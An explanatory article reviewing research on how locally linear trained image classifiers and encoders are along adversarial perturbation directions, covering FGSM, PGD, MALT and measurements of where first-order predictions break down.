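# How locally linear trained neural networks are along adversarial directions

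## What local linearity means, and why it was proposed as a cause

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep image classifiers. They changed photographs by amounts that people can hardly see, and a network that had classified the originals correctly then labelled the altered copies as ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that this happens because trained networks respond to small input changes almost as a linear function would. When a linear function has many inputs, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in its output.

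Local linearity is the degree to which a network's output near an input can be predicted from its value and gradient at that input. Every differentiable function is approximately linear close enough to a given point. The dispute is over how far from the input this approximation stays accurate, and whether that distance is at least the size of an adversarial perturbation.

### Scores, gradients and budgets

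An image classifier takes an image's n pixel values and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has n = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls.

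The input gradient of the loss is a list of n derivatives, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. For an output with several components, such as the full set of logits, the gradients stack into a matrix, the Jacobian. Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation, g for the gradient at x and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a smooth loss, the Taylor expansion is then

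L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The term g·δ is the first-order prediction of the change. Everything after it is the Taylor error, which shrinks faster than δ does.

Researchers often measure the size of δ by its max norm or its Euclidean norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack's budget, ε, is the limit on one of these norms. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1, so one gray level is 1/255. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allowed changes of up to 8 gray levels. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, allowed up to 4 on ImageNet. Budgets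 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are far larger because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable under heavy distortion. The 2014 paper's MNIST budget was 0.25, or about 64 gray levels.

Moving each of 150,528 pixel values by one gray level produces a perturbation of Euclidean length √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion to state Euclidean lengths as root-mean-square gray levels. The root-mean-square value is only an average, so a perturbation of length 1.52 could also change just four pixel values, each by about three quarters of the full range.

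### One-step attacks, iterative attacks and adversarial training

Suppose the loss really were linear near the image. The worst perturbation within a max-norm budget would then follow from arithmetic. The change g·δ is a sum of n products, and each product is largest when its pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

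δ = ε · sign(g)

Under a max-norm budget of ε, the best step to first order is ε times the sign of the gradient. Finding it takes one gradient computation, and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under a Euclidean budget, the best direction is the gradient itself, and the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, the increase in loss is ε times the gradient's size in the dual norm. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still explains adversarial examples by this calculation.

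Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not rely on one gradient for the whole distance. It takes a short step along the gradient's sign, moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats. For their CIFAR-10 budget of 8 gray levels, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 gray levels, seven of them in training and twenty in their hardest test. (The procedure climbs the loss; the name comes from descending on its negative.)

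Adversarial training repeatedly runs such an attack on the current network and updates the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues formulate the goal as finding the weights that minimize the average, over training examples, of the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this method with FGSM to a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

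### The 2014 hypothesis

Before 2014, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the input space that random sampling almost never hits, and others attributed them to extreme nonlinearity. One of Szegedy and colleagues' own results fits poorly with these explanations. On MNIST, they also attacked softmax classifiers with no hidden layer, which compute purely linear scores before the softmax. A lightly regularized classifier of this kind was about as easy to fool as a sigmoid network with two hidden layers. Reducing accuracy on the training digits to zero took an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale) for the linear classifier and 0.058 for the sigmoid network.

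Goodfellow and colleagues started from that fact. A linear score is a dot product, w·x, of weights and inputs. Adding δ changes it by w·δ. Set each entry of δ to ε times the sign of the matching weight, and every product comes out positive. If the weights have average size m, the score moves by

ε · m · n

This perturbation has max norm ε regardless of the number of inputs, but its effect on the score adds up across all of them.

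With n = 150,528, a change of one gray level (ε = 1/255) and m = 0.01, the score moves by about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class decision, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other. If the signs are chosen at random instead, most of the products cancel, and for weights of roughly equal size the typical change is ε · m · √n, or about 0.015. This is nearly 400 times smaller, although each pixel changes by the same amount. The difference explains why a network can tolerate visible noise but fail on invisible adjustments. It also explains why training on noise helps so little. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, its error on FGSM examples was still 86.2%.

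The argument so far concerns linear models. Its extension to deep networks was a conjecture that they are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", based mainly on how they are designed. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to optimize. Rectified linear units and maxout units are piecewise linear, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay in the non-saturating, nearly linear part of the curve.

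The supporting experiments were mostly FGSM attacks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the one-step attack produced error rates of 99.9% in a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network. One network's logits looked piecewise linear when plotted along the attack direction. Transfer between models was also evidence, since the same perturbed digits often fool different models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both erred on an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored points, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. One would expect this kind of agreement if networks trained on the same data all resemble one linear classifier.

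The FGSM results are weaker evidence for linearity than they seem. An FGSM step can change the label even if the loss curves sharply along the way, as long as the loss is high enough at the end of the step. A successful attack therefore shows only that the gradient helped find a direction that changes the label.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also criticized the arithmetic for holding m fixed as n grows, since standard initialization shrinks the weights in proportion to 1/√n. With that correction, the worst-case change grows as √n instead of n. For 150,528 inputs and weights of size 1/√n, changing every input by one gray level in the worst-case direction moves the score by about 1.5. That is less than 5.9 but still 388 times the effect of random signs. In their experiments, the dependence on input size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training and weakened only under stronger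 regularization.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the clean score w·x can also grow with n, leaving the ratio of perturbation to score unchanged. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at both sizes. At either size, fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits required a change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also built a toy problem, with images black or white on the right half and noisy on the left, where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples because changing its answer requires visibly changing half the image.

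The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. When a digit is enlarged, neighbouring pixels carry the same information, so the clean score grows along with the perturbation's effect. With random initial weights, the clean score stays about the same size at every resolution, so the perturbation's effect grows relative to it. Tanay and Griffin seem right that linearity alone is not enough to explain adversarial examples, since the slope must also be steep compared with the clean score's margin. But they mostly object to the claim that linear functions are fragile. The hypothesis also claims that trained networks are close to linear over the length of an attack, which can be tested separately.

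### Three scales

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given image each unit is either on or off. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies by constants and adds, so the whole network computes one affine function of the pixels (a linear function plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, describe such regions for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, using 3,072 linear inequalities, one per unit, and another 1,568 for the limits on pixel values.

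A ReLU network is linear by construction within any region of input space where no unit switches on or off. Over long distances it is not linear, because units switch and the gradient changes. The gradient has to change for the network to do better than a linear classifier.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) classify perturbations by length, with inputs scaled to have Euclidean length √n. Perturbations of a length comparable to √n are macroscopic, and at that scale the function may be very complicated. Much shorter perturbations are mesoscopic, including the adversarial perturbations in their random networks, which have a length of around 1. For ReLU networks they add a microscopic scale, far below length 1, where the abrupt switching of units needs separate treatment. Melamed and colleagues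 define the mesoscopic scale as the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example.

The 2014 hypothesis depends on how linear neural networks are over changes of a few gray levels. Networks are piecewise linear at microscopic distances and highly nonlinear at macroscopic ones, but neither fact determines how they behave at this intermediate scale.

A network can be approximately linear along a path even if the path crosses many linear pieces. For example, if a score rises along a path through two hundred pieces whose slopes all lie between 0.98 and 1.02, a straight line predicts its rise to within 2%. Zhang and Wu found something similar on MNIST, where the gradient in one region pointed in much the same direction as the gradients in surrounding regions. But they reached those regions by moving parallel to the local decision boundaries, so the finding may not apply to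 adversarial directions. Networks with smooth activation functions generally have no linear regions to count, but they can still be very nearly linear.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If trained networks are close to linear on the mesoscopic scale, four things should hold up to the attack's budget:

- Each logit, plotted against the size of a perturbation along an adversarial direction, should trace a nearly straight line.
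- One gradient step of size ε should do almost as much damage as many small steps within the same budget, because recomputing the gradient would add little.
- The gradient should stay nearly constant between the image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues measure this as the length of the change in the gradient divided by the length of the gradient at the start.
- Second-order terms should be small, with ½ δᵀHδ only a minor fraction of g·δ.

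A lemma by Bubeck and colleagues shows that if the gradient is nearly constant, a single step along it changes the score by close to the amount that the first-order approximation predicts. The relative error in that prediction is at most the largest relative change in the gradient within the length of the step. For example, if the gradient varies by no more than 20% within that distance, a step predicted to lower the score by 5 will lower it by between 4 and 6.

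Each of these predictions can hold without local linearity, so one can hold while another fails. A single step may flip the label even when the first-order prediction is badly wrong about the size of the change. The logits can also change linearly along the path while the gradient's components perpendicular to it vary. The Hessian at the image describes only the immediate neighbourhood. For the logits of a ReLU network, it is zero wherever it exists, because their slope changes only at the boundaries between linear regions.

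Whether each prediction holds also depends on ε, the maximum perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues remark that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those PGD finds, and they report no such agreement at larger ε. The predictions may therefore hold for a network when ε is one gray level but fail when it is eight.

### Linear in which output, and linear as opposed to flat

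Results also depend on whether a researcher tracks the logits or the loss, because the cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the logits. In a perfectly linear two-class model whose correct class leads by 5, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.0067. If the worst-case change of 5.9 from the earlier example reduces the lead to −0.9, the loss rises by 1.23, about thirty times the rise of about 0.04 predicted from the gradient at the start. The logits change exactly linearly, so all of the Taylor error comes from the loss function, which is almost flat while the model is confident and steepens as the lead disappears.

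Internal features are in some respects a stricter test of local linearity than logits. Szymkowiak and colleagues study image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a vector of features. They compare the length and direction of the vector's actual displacement with those predicted by the encoder's Jacobian. A feature vector has hundreds or thousands of components, and it can change nonlinearly in ways that don't affect the output of a classifier's final layer. The features may therefore stop changing linearly while the difference between two logits is still close to its linear prediction.

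Slope is a separate property again. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) makes the separation explicit with a bound on how much any perturbation within the budget can change the loss:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ

Here γ is the largest Taylor error anywhere within the budget. A steep straight line has γ = 0 but is easy to attack. If a function is flat at x but curves upward nearby, its vulnerability comes entirely from γ. Keeping the loss stable requires both the slope term and γ to be small, so local linearity alone implies neither robustness nor fragility.

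Training can change the slope without changing the linear range. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a departure scale, the smallest perturbation at which the response differs from the first-order prediction by more than 10%. They measured it along random directions in versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that had undergone adversarial training with Euclidean budgets from 0.03 to 5. The mean squared length of the predicted response fell by a factor of about 1,700 over those budgets, but the median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, about the same as for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

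*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on ImageNet, robustly trained models had a linearity error about 100 times smaller than an ordinarily trained one. This appears to conflict with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but the error is a squared difference between loss values, measured in absolute terms. Dividing a function's slope and curvature by ten makes the squared error 100 times smaller, but leaves the error relative to the predicted change, and therefore the departure scale, unchanged.

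## How class scores change along an adversarial direction

The most direct test of local linearity needs one image and one direction. A researcher picks a direction v, usually from the gradient, evaluates the network at x + tv for increasing values of t, and records every logit. The first-order prediction for the logit of class k, written z_k, is a straight line:

z_k(x) + t · (∇z_k · v)

Here ∇z_k is the gradient of that logit at the original image. Plotting the actual curve over this line shows where the two separate and how far apart they are when the predicted label changes.

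The comparison with the predicted line matters because a response can look straight but have a different slope from the one the gradient at x predicts. For example, a logit could change slope just after x and then stay straight all the way to the adversarial example, in which case the first-order prediction would be wrong for almost the whole distance.

### The 2014 plot

Goodfellow and colleagues moved a single MNIST digit, a 4, forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted all ten logits of an ordinarily trained maxout network against ε. They describe the curves as "conspicuously piecewise linear". Wrong labels persist over a wide range of ε, and the predictions become very extreme as the image stops resembling a digit.

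The long runs of wrong labels are evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, because the perturbation only has to have a positive dot product with the loss gradient and be long enough. If the logits were exactly linear in ε, any two would cross at most once, so each class would have the highest logit on a single unbroken interval or nowhere. Many curved functions also cross only once, so unbroken intervals don't show that the logits are linear.

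The straightness of the curves is also less informative than it looks, because a maxout network is piecewise linear along every line by construction. The plot shows, in addition, that the pieces are long enough, or similar enough in slope, for the curves to look straight. An attack uses only the part of the curve near the centre, but the plot extends well past the budget of 0.25, to values of ε at which the image is no longer a digit.

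One example shows that a trained network can respond this way along an attack direction, but not how often this happens or whether a larger network does the same on photographs. Two years later, Goodfellow's lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016) included a plot of logits under the heading "Nearly Linear Responses in Practice".

The 2014 paper's evidence from whole test sets was indirect. Besides the 89.4% error rate on MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10. (This ε applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.) The networks' average confidence in their mistakes was 97.6% on MNIST and 96.6% on CIFAR-10. A wrong class with a probability of 97.6% leads every other class by at least 3.7 logits, so a typical successful step went far past the point where the label changed. The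 label could therefore have changed even if the first-order prediction was quite inaccurate.

### Label maps in two dimensions

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow extended the test from a line to a plane in a 2016 book chapter. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) reproduces their maps of the predicted labels for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Each map is centred on a randomly chosen image. The horizontal axis is the gradient attack direction, the vertical axis is a random direction orthogonal to it, and both run from −ε to ε. White points get the same label as the central image, and other shades mark other labels. Researchers call these maps "church window plots", after stained glass.

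If a two-class model were linear and the horizontal axis of such a map were the gradient, the boundary would be a straight vertical line, because moving orthogonally to the gradient doesn't change the score. With more classes, the boundary would consist of straight segments. Pal and Vidal describe the boundaries on the reproduced maps as approximately linear.

Maps from other studies look different depending on the plane chosen. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (2019) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy, the decision boundary was much farther away along a random direction than along FGSM and other attack directions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) presents several slices through the same test image because each illustrates something different. Comparing maps of different images can also mislead. *DeepAdversaries*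 (2021), a study of galaxy classifiers, rescales each map's axes to its own image, so equal distances on two of its maps may not represent equal perturbations.

A label map is also a weaker test of linearity than a logit plot, because a boundary can be flat even when the logits are nonlinear. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds its rival's by s³, where s is a linear function of the pixels that falls from 1 at the image to 0 at the boundary. The boundary is then flat, but the logit difference initially falls three times as fast as s, so a first-order prediction places the boundary at a third of its true distance.

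Pal and Vidal's experiments show that the error from linearizing a network can be large. They trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, then compared its accuracy under attack with that of a linearized model, which replaces the network around each image with its first-order approximation. Both were 99.9% accurate on clean images. After one gradient step, the linearized model's accuracy was 48.3% and the network's was 63.0%. The two models therefore predicted different labels for at least one image in seven, and the linearized model overstated the attack's damage overall.

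After a ten-step PGD attack, the error was larger and in the opposite direction. The network's accuracy fell to 47.7%, but the linearized model still classified 85.6% of the same perturbed images correctly. Pal and Vidal attribute this to PGD following the real network's gradients, which the linearized model doesn't share. They use the CIFAR-10 maps to argue that local linearity partly holds for real classifiers. "Partly" seems right, because at this budget, predictions based on the gradient at the image were often wrong about which perturbations would succeed.

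### Predicting the smallest perturbation that fools a network

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues turned the logit plot into a numerical prediction they could check on every test image. They used the Euclidean version of FGSM, which moves the image a distance ε along the loss gradient itself, and asked how large ε must be to change the label.

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, with one row per class, and let e be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is Jᵀe. The attack adds ε · Jᵀe / ‖Jᵀe‖ to the image, where the double bars denote Euclidean length. Multiplying this perturbation by J gives the first-order change in the logits:

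ε · Γ, where Γ = J Jᵀe / ‖Jᵀe‖

Each entry Γ_k is the rate at which one logit changes per unit of distance. Number the classes by their logits on the clean image, so that class 1 is the prediction, and write Δ_j for its lead over class j. The lead shrinks at the rate Γ_j − Γ_1 and reaches zero at

ε_j = Δ_j / (Γ_j − Γ_1)

The predicted smallest fooling ε is the smallest ε at which any other class is predicted to draw level with the original top class. For example, if the runner-up trails by 5 logits and gains 2 per unit of ε, it draws level at ε = 2.5. If a third class trails by 8 but gains 4 per unit, it draws level at ε = 2, so the prediction is 2.

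For one training example, Cubuk and colleagues plotted the actual logits over these straight lines. The lines matched the logits closely at small ε and gave a good estimate of where the top two logits crossed. For every image in the MNIST test set, they then plotted the predicted smallest ε that fools the network against the true value. The predictions cluster tightly around the true values when the true value is small and scatter more as it grows.

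Some of this agreement is unavoidable for images with small true values, because the network nearly misclassified them anyway and the distance to the label change is so short. The scatter among images with larger true values is more informative. It shows that the gradient at the starting point predicts less reliably where their labels change.

A cruder version of the formula still worked fairly well. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 gray levels, the runner-up was the first class to overtake the top class. Cubuk and colleagues therefore kept only Δ_2, the top class's initial lead over the runner-up, and replaced each image's own rates with dataset averages. The resulting estimates were still strongly correlated with the true values, so the size of the initial lead accounts for much of the variation between images.

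This simplified formula also predicts how error rates grow with attack size. An attack of size ε fools the images whose lead is below some multiple of ε. Many images have very small leads, and the number with leads below a small threshold is roughly proportional to that threshold. The error added by the attack should then be proportional to ε. For ImageNet models attacked with FGSM, Cubuk and colleagues found that the added error grew as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.1, as long as ε was below 0.2 gray levels. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the power was 0.99 up to one gray level.

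An ε of 0.2 gray levels is a twentieth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4 and too small a change for an ordinary image file to store, but it already added 10 to 25 percentage points of error in every ImageNet model studied. The error levels off at larger ε, but that alone doesn't show that the logits have begun to curve. The error would also level off in a linear model once the attack had fooled the images whose correct class led by only a small margin. The error rates are therefore consistent with linear responses at very small ε, but they aren't enough to determine where linearity ends.

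Cubuk and colleagues offered their results as an alternative to the linearity hypothesis. They attributed adversarial examples mainly to networks' uncertainty, with many images close to a tie between two classes. But their formula calculates the fooling distance by dividing the lead by the rate at which it shrinks, so the distance depends on both. In a two-class model, multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both the lead and the rate by ten, so the fooling distance doesn't change.

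They tested the idea by training networks with a penalty on uncertain predictions, which enlarged the leads. These networks were more robust to attacks computed from their own gradients, but not significantly more robust to attacks computed on a separate network. This is hard to reconcile with the view that small leads are the main cause of vulnerability, since larger leads should have helped against both kinds of attack.

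### How much the gradient changes within the budget

Cubuk and colleagues compared logits on MNIST, where a network has only 784 inputs. Melamed and colleagues took measurements on much larger classifiers, at the budgets researchers use to evaluate robustness. They chose two adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. One was Swin-L, a large transformer for ImageNet, with a budget of 4 gray levels. The other was WRN-28-10, a wide residual network for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), with a budget of 8 gray levels.

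For each test image they built two perturbations. The random one changed every pixel value by +ε or −ε, with the sign chosen at random. The adversarial one was the network's gradient at the image, scaled so that its max norm was ε. They divided each perturbation into 100 equal steps and computed the gradient at every step. Their main measure was

α = ‖∇N(x + v_i) − ∇N(x)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

where N is the network's output and v_i is the perturbation after i steps. An α of 0 means that the gradient hasn't changed. It reaches 1 when the gradient has changed by as much as its original length, for instance by vanishing or by turning 60 degrees without changing length. A second measure, α_part, uses the same denominator but compares the gradients at consecutive steps.

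These networks were less linear along the gradient direction, which attacks use, than along random directions. Along random directions, α and α_part both stayed very small and varied little between images. Along the gradient direction, α_part stayed very small, but α grew larger and varied a lot between images. Distance doesn't explain the difference, because the adversarial perturbation was generally shorter in Euclidean length than the random one. When the gradient is scaled to a max norm of ε, only its largest entries reach ε in size.

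A small α_part is weak evidence for linearity, because small changes can accumulate. If each of 100 steps changed the gradient by 1% of its original length, always in the same direction, α would reach 1 by the end. The overall α is the better measure. Melamed and colleagues emphasize that its average was nearly the same for the two models, although the ImageNet model has almost 50 times as many inputs as the other. Their definition of near-linearity requires α to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, which they prove for a simplified two-layer network. A nearly constant average is consistent with that definition but doesn't confirm it. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input size.

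For several images, Melamed and colleagues again took 100 steps along an adversarial direction, and plotted the actual logits beside their first-order predictions. The actual curves closely resembled the predicted lines, though they were not exactly straight.

The logits can follow the lines more closely than α would suggest, because α also counts changes in the gradient perpendicular to the path.

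Both models were adversarially trained, which tends to make a network's response smoother, so the measurements can't be generalized to ordinary networks such as the one in the 2014 plot. Melamed and colleagues remark that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at the mesoscopic scale, citing the higher success rates of multi-step attacks.

### Choosing targets by linear extrapolation

Melamed and colleagues use near-linearity in an attack called MALT ("mesoscopic almost linearity targeting"). Many strong attacks are targeted, meaning they push an image towards one chosen wrong class. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, and trying them all would take too long. AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks for evaluating robust models, tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

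In a linear model this isn't the best choice. Write w_k for the weights of class k, and let class 1 be the prediction. The shortest Euclidean perturbation that brings class j level has length

(z_1 − z_j) / ‖w_j − w_1‖

The numerator is the gap that the attack has to close, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which moving in any direction can close it. A class that trails by 6 logits and can gain 3 per unit of distance is 2 units away. A class that trails by 4 and can gain 1 per unit is 4 units away, although its logit is higher. This formula uses the best direction for each class, while Cubuk and colleagues' similar formula measures every class along the one direction that raises the loss.

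MALT applies the linear formula to a neural network by replacing the weights with the gradients of the logits at the clean image. It computes the resulting ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and selects the nine that appear closest. It then attacks each one with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For two of the images on which MALT succeeded and AutoAttack failed, the successful target classes had the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

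On Swin-L, MALT reduced accuracy under attack to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, and ran about five times faster. The difference in accuracy amounts to three of the 5,000 test images. On the other four ImageNet models, it was one to three images. On every model Melamed and colleagues tested, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with differences of at most 0.07 percentage points, but there they kept the best of five MALT runs, which could account for gaps that small.

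The gain in speed is the more substantial result. MALT and AutoAttack both run APGD against nine target classes, but MALT saves time by leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks, which its better choice of targets made unnecessary on these models. One of those attacks, a random search that uses no gradients, can take 5,000 evaluations of the network per image. Melamed and colleagues count at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image for MALT and up to 9,727 for AutoAttack.

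This success doesn't depend on an accurate first-order prediction, because MALT uses the linear formula only to rank classes. An error that stretches every distance by a similar factor has little effect on the ranking. A useful class only has to rank in the top nine, and APGD then recomputes the gradient at each step, which corrects for changes along the way. The formula also gives Euclidean distances, although the attack's budget limits the max norm, for which the linear calculation would divide by the sum of the absolute gradient differences. MALT's success is therefore evidence that gradients at the clean image help identify which classes the attack can reach, but it doesn't establish how accurately those gradients predict the logits. Determining that requires measuring the prediction error as a function of perturbation size.

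The agreement may also be worst for the images that are hardest to attack. For one of the images on which AutoAttack failed, the logits along MALT's successful path looked less linear than in the other examples. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear along adversarial directions for such images, and that these images cause the large variation in α. They leave the question to future work.

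Selection could produce part of this pattern. When the first-order prediction is accurate and the allowed perturbation is large enough to change the label, almost any gradient attack will succeed. The images still classified correctly after a strong attack will therefore more often be ones where the gradient at the starting point predicted the scores poorly. If so, an average over all test images will overstate how linear the network is on the images where a strong attack succeeds and a weak one fails.

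## How large a perturbation the first-order prediction survives

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the error of the first-order prediction in seven trained image encoders. They perturbed each image by increasing amounts and recorded the first distance at which the encoder's features no longer matched the Jacobian's prediction. For most images that distance was a fraction of one gray level, far below the perturbation budgets that attacks use.

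### The size ratio, the mean cosine and the departure scale

Write Φ(x) for the feature vector of image x, J for its Jacobian at x, u for a direction of length one and η for the distance moved along it. The features actually move by Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x), and the first-order prediction is ηJu. Both are vectors, so the prediction can be wrong about the length of the movement, its direction or both. Two statistics keep these errors apart:

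- The size ratio, r, is the average squared length of the actual movement divided by the average squared length of the predicted one.
- The mean cosine, c, is the average cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted movements.

The averages run over whatever set of directions is under test, and both statistics equal 1 if the encoder is linear. The departure scale at 10% tolerance is the smallest η at which r leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or c falls below 0.9. (The upper limit is 1/0.9, so that moving too far and moving too little by the same factor count equally.)

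For example, if an encoder has two features and the Jacobian predicts a movement of (3, 4) per gray level along one direction, the prediction at half a gray level is (1.5, 2). If the features move by (1.5, 1.9), the ratio of squared lengths is r = 5.86/6.25 = 0.94 and the cosine c is almost exactly 1, so the prediction holds. At one gray level the prediction is (3, 4). If the features move by (3, 3), then r = 18/25 = 0.72 and c = 0.99, so the departure scale lies between half a gray level and one. A movement of (5, 0) would also count as a departure, because its cosine with the prediction is only 0.6 even though its length matches.

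A 10% tolerance restricts length more tightly than direction. Keeping the squared length within 10% keeps the length within about 5%, but a cosine of 0.9 allows an angle of 26 degrees. A movement of the predicted length at that angle misses its predicted endpoint by 45% of that length.

Szymkowiak and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, and 17 distances from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels, each about 1.8 times the one before. All distances are root-mean-square changes per pixel value. For each image they drew 2,048 random directions, in opposite pairs. They also tested the procedure on artificial encoders whose departure scales they could calculate, and the measured scales were within 2% of the calculated ones for every image.

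### Random directions

Three of the encoders learned from labelled photographs: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, and the vision transformer ViT-S/16. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-T learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned to match images with captions. The table gives median departure scales in gray levels. The last column is for the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest movement.

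| Encoder | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.0066 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.0066 or less |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.0066 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.0066 or less |

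In every encoder, at least 94% of the images had a departure scale below one gray level along random directions. Saving an ordinary image file rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. The median departure scale was smaller than this rounding error in every encoder except DINOv2.

Neither the choice of tolerance nor the fine grain of random noise explains the short distances. A 50% tolerance allows the features to move between 71% and 141% of the predicted length and up to 60 degrees from the predicted direction, and six of the seven medians are still below one gray level. When Szymkowiak and colleagues restricted the noise to particular spatial frequencies in the three supervised encoders, including very smooth patterns, the medians were between 0.07 and 0.40. Images with fine texture, such as grass or foliage, tended to have longer departure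 scales than images with large smooth areas.

Past the departure scale, the features at first move farther than predicted. The median size ratio peaked between 0.66 and 3.7 gray levels, depending on the encoder, and its peak value ranged from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. By 4 to 20 gray levels the ratio had fallen back below 1. To explain this rise and fall, the researchers tracked the velocity of the features in four encoders as the image moved steadily along u. The features sped up and also turned. Their mean squared speed along the path rose to between 2.3 and 6.3 times its starting value, which at first carried them farther than predicted. As the path kept turning, more of the movement cancelled out, until the features were closer to their starting point than predicted.

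The Jacobian can underestimate the effect of noise because ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 features, so a linear approximation must predict no change in the features along at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. In most images, however, by the time a perturbation within those dimensions reached around one gray level, it changed the features as much as the approximation predicts for a typical random direction.

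### The most sensitive directions

Random noise rarely fools a classifier, so we can learn little about attacks from the departure scale along random directions alone. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian gives more relevant directions, a perpendicular set ranked by how far the features should move per unit of distance in the input. In these encoders, the first-order prediction is that a step along the top-ranked direction moves the features roughly 130 to 220 times as far as a random step of the same length.

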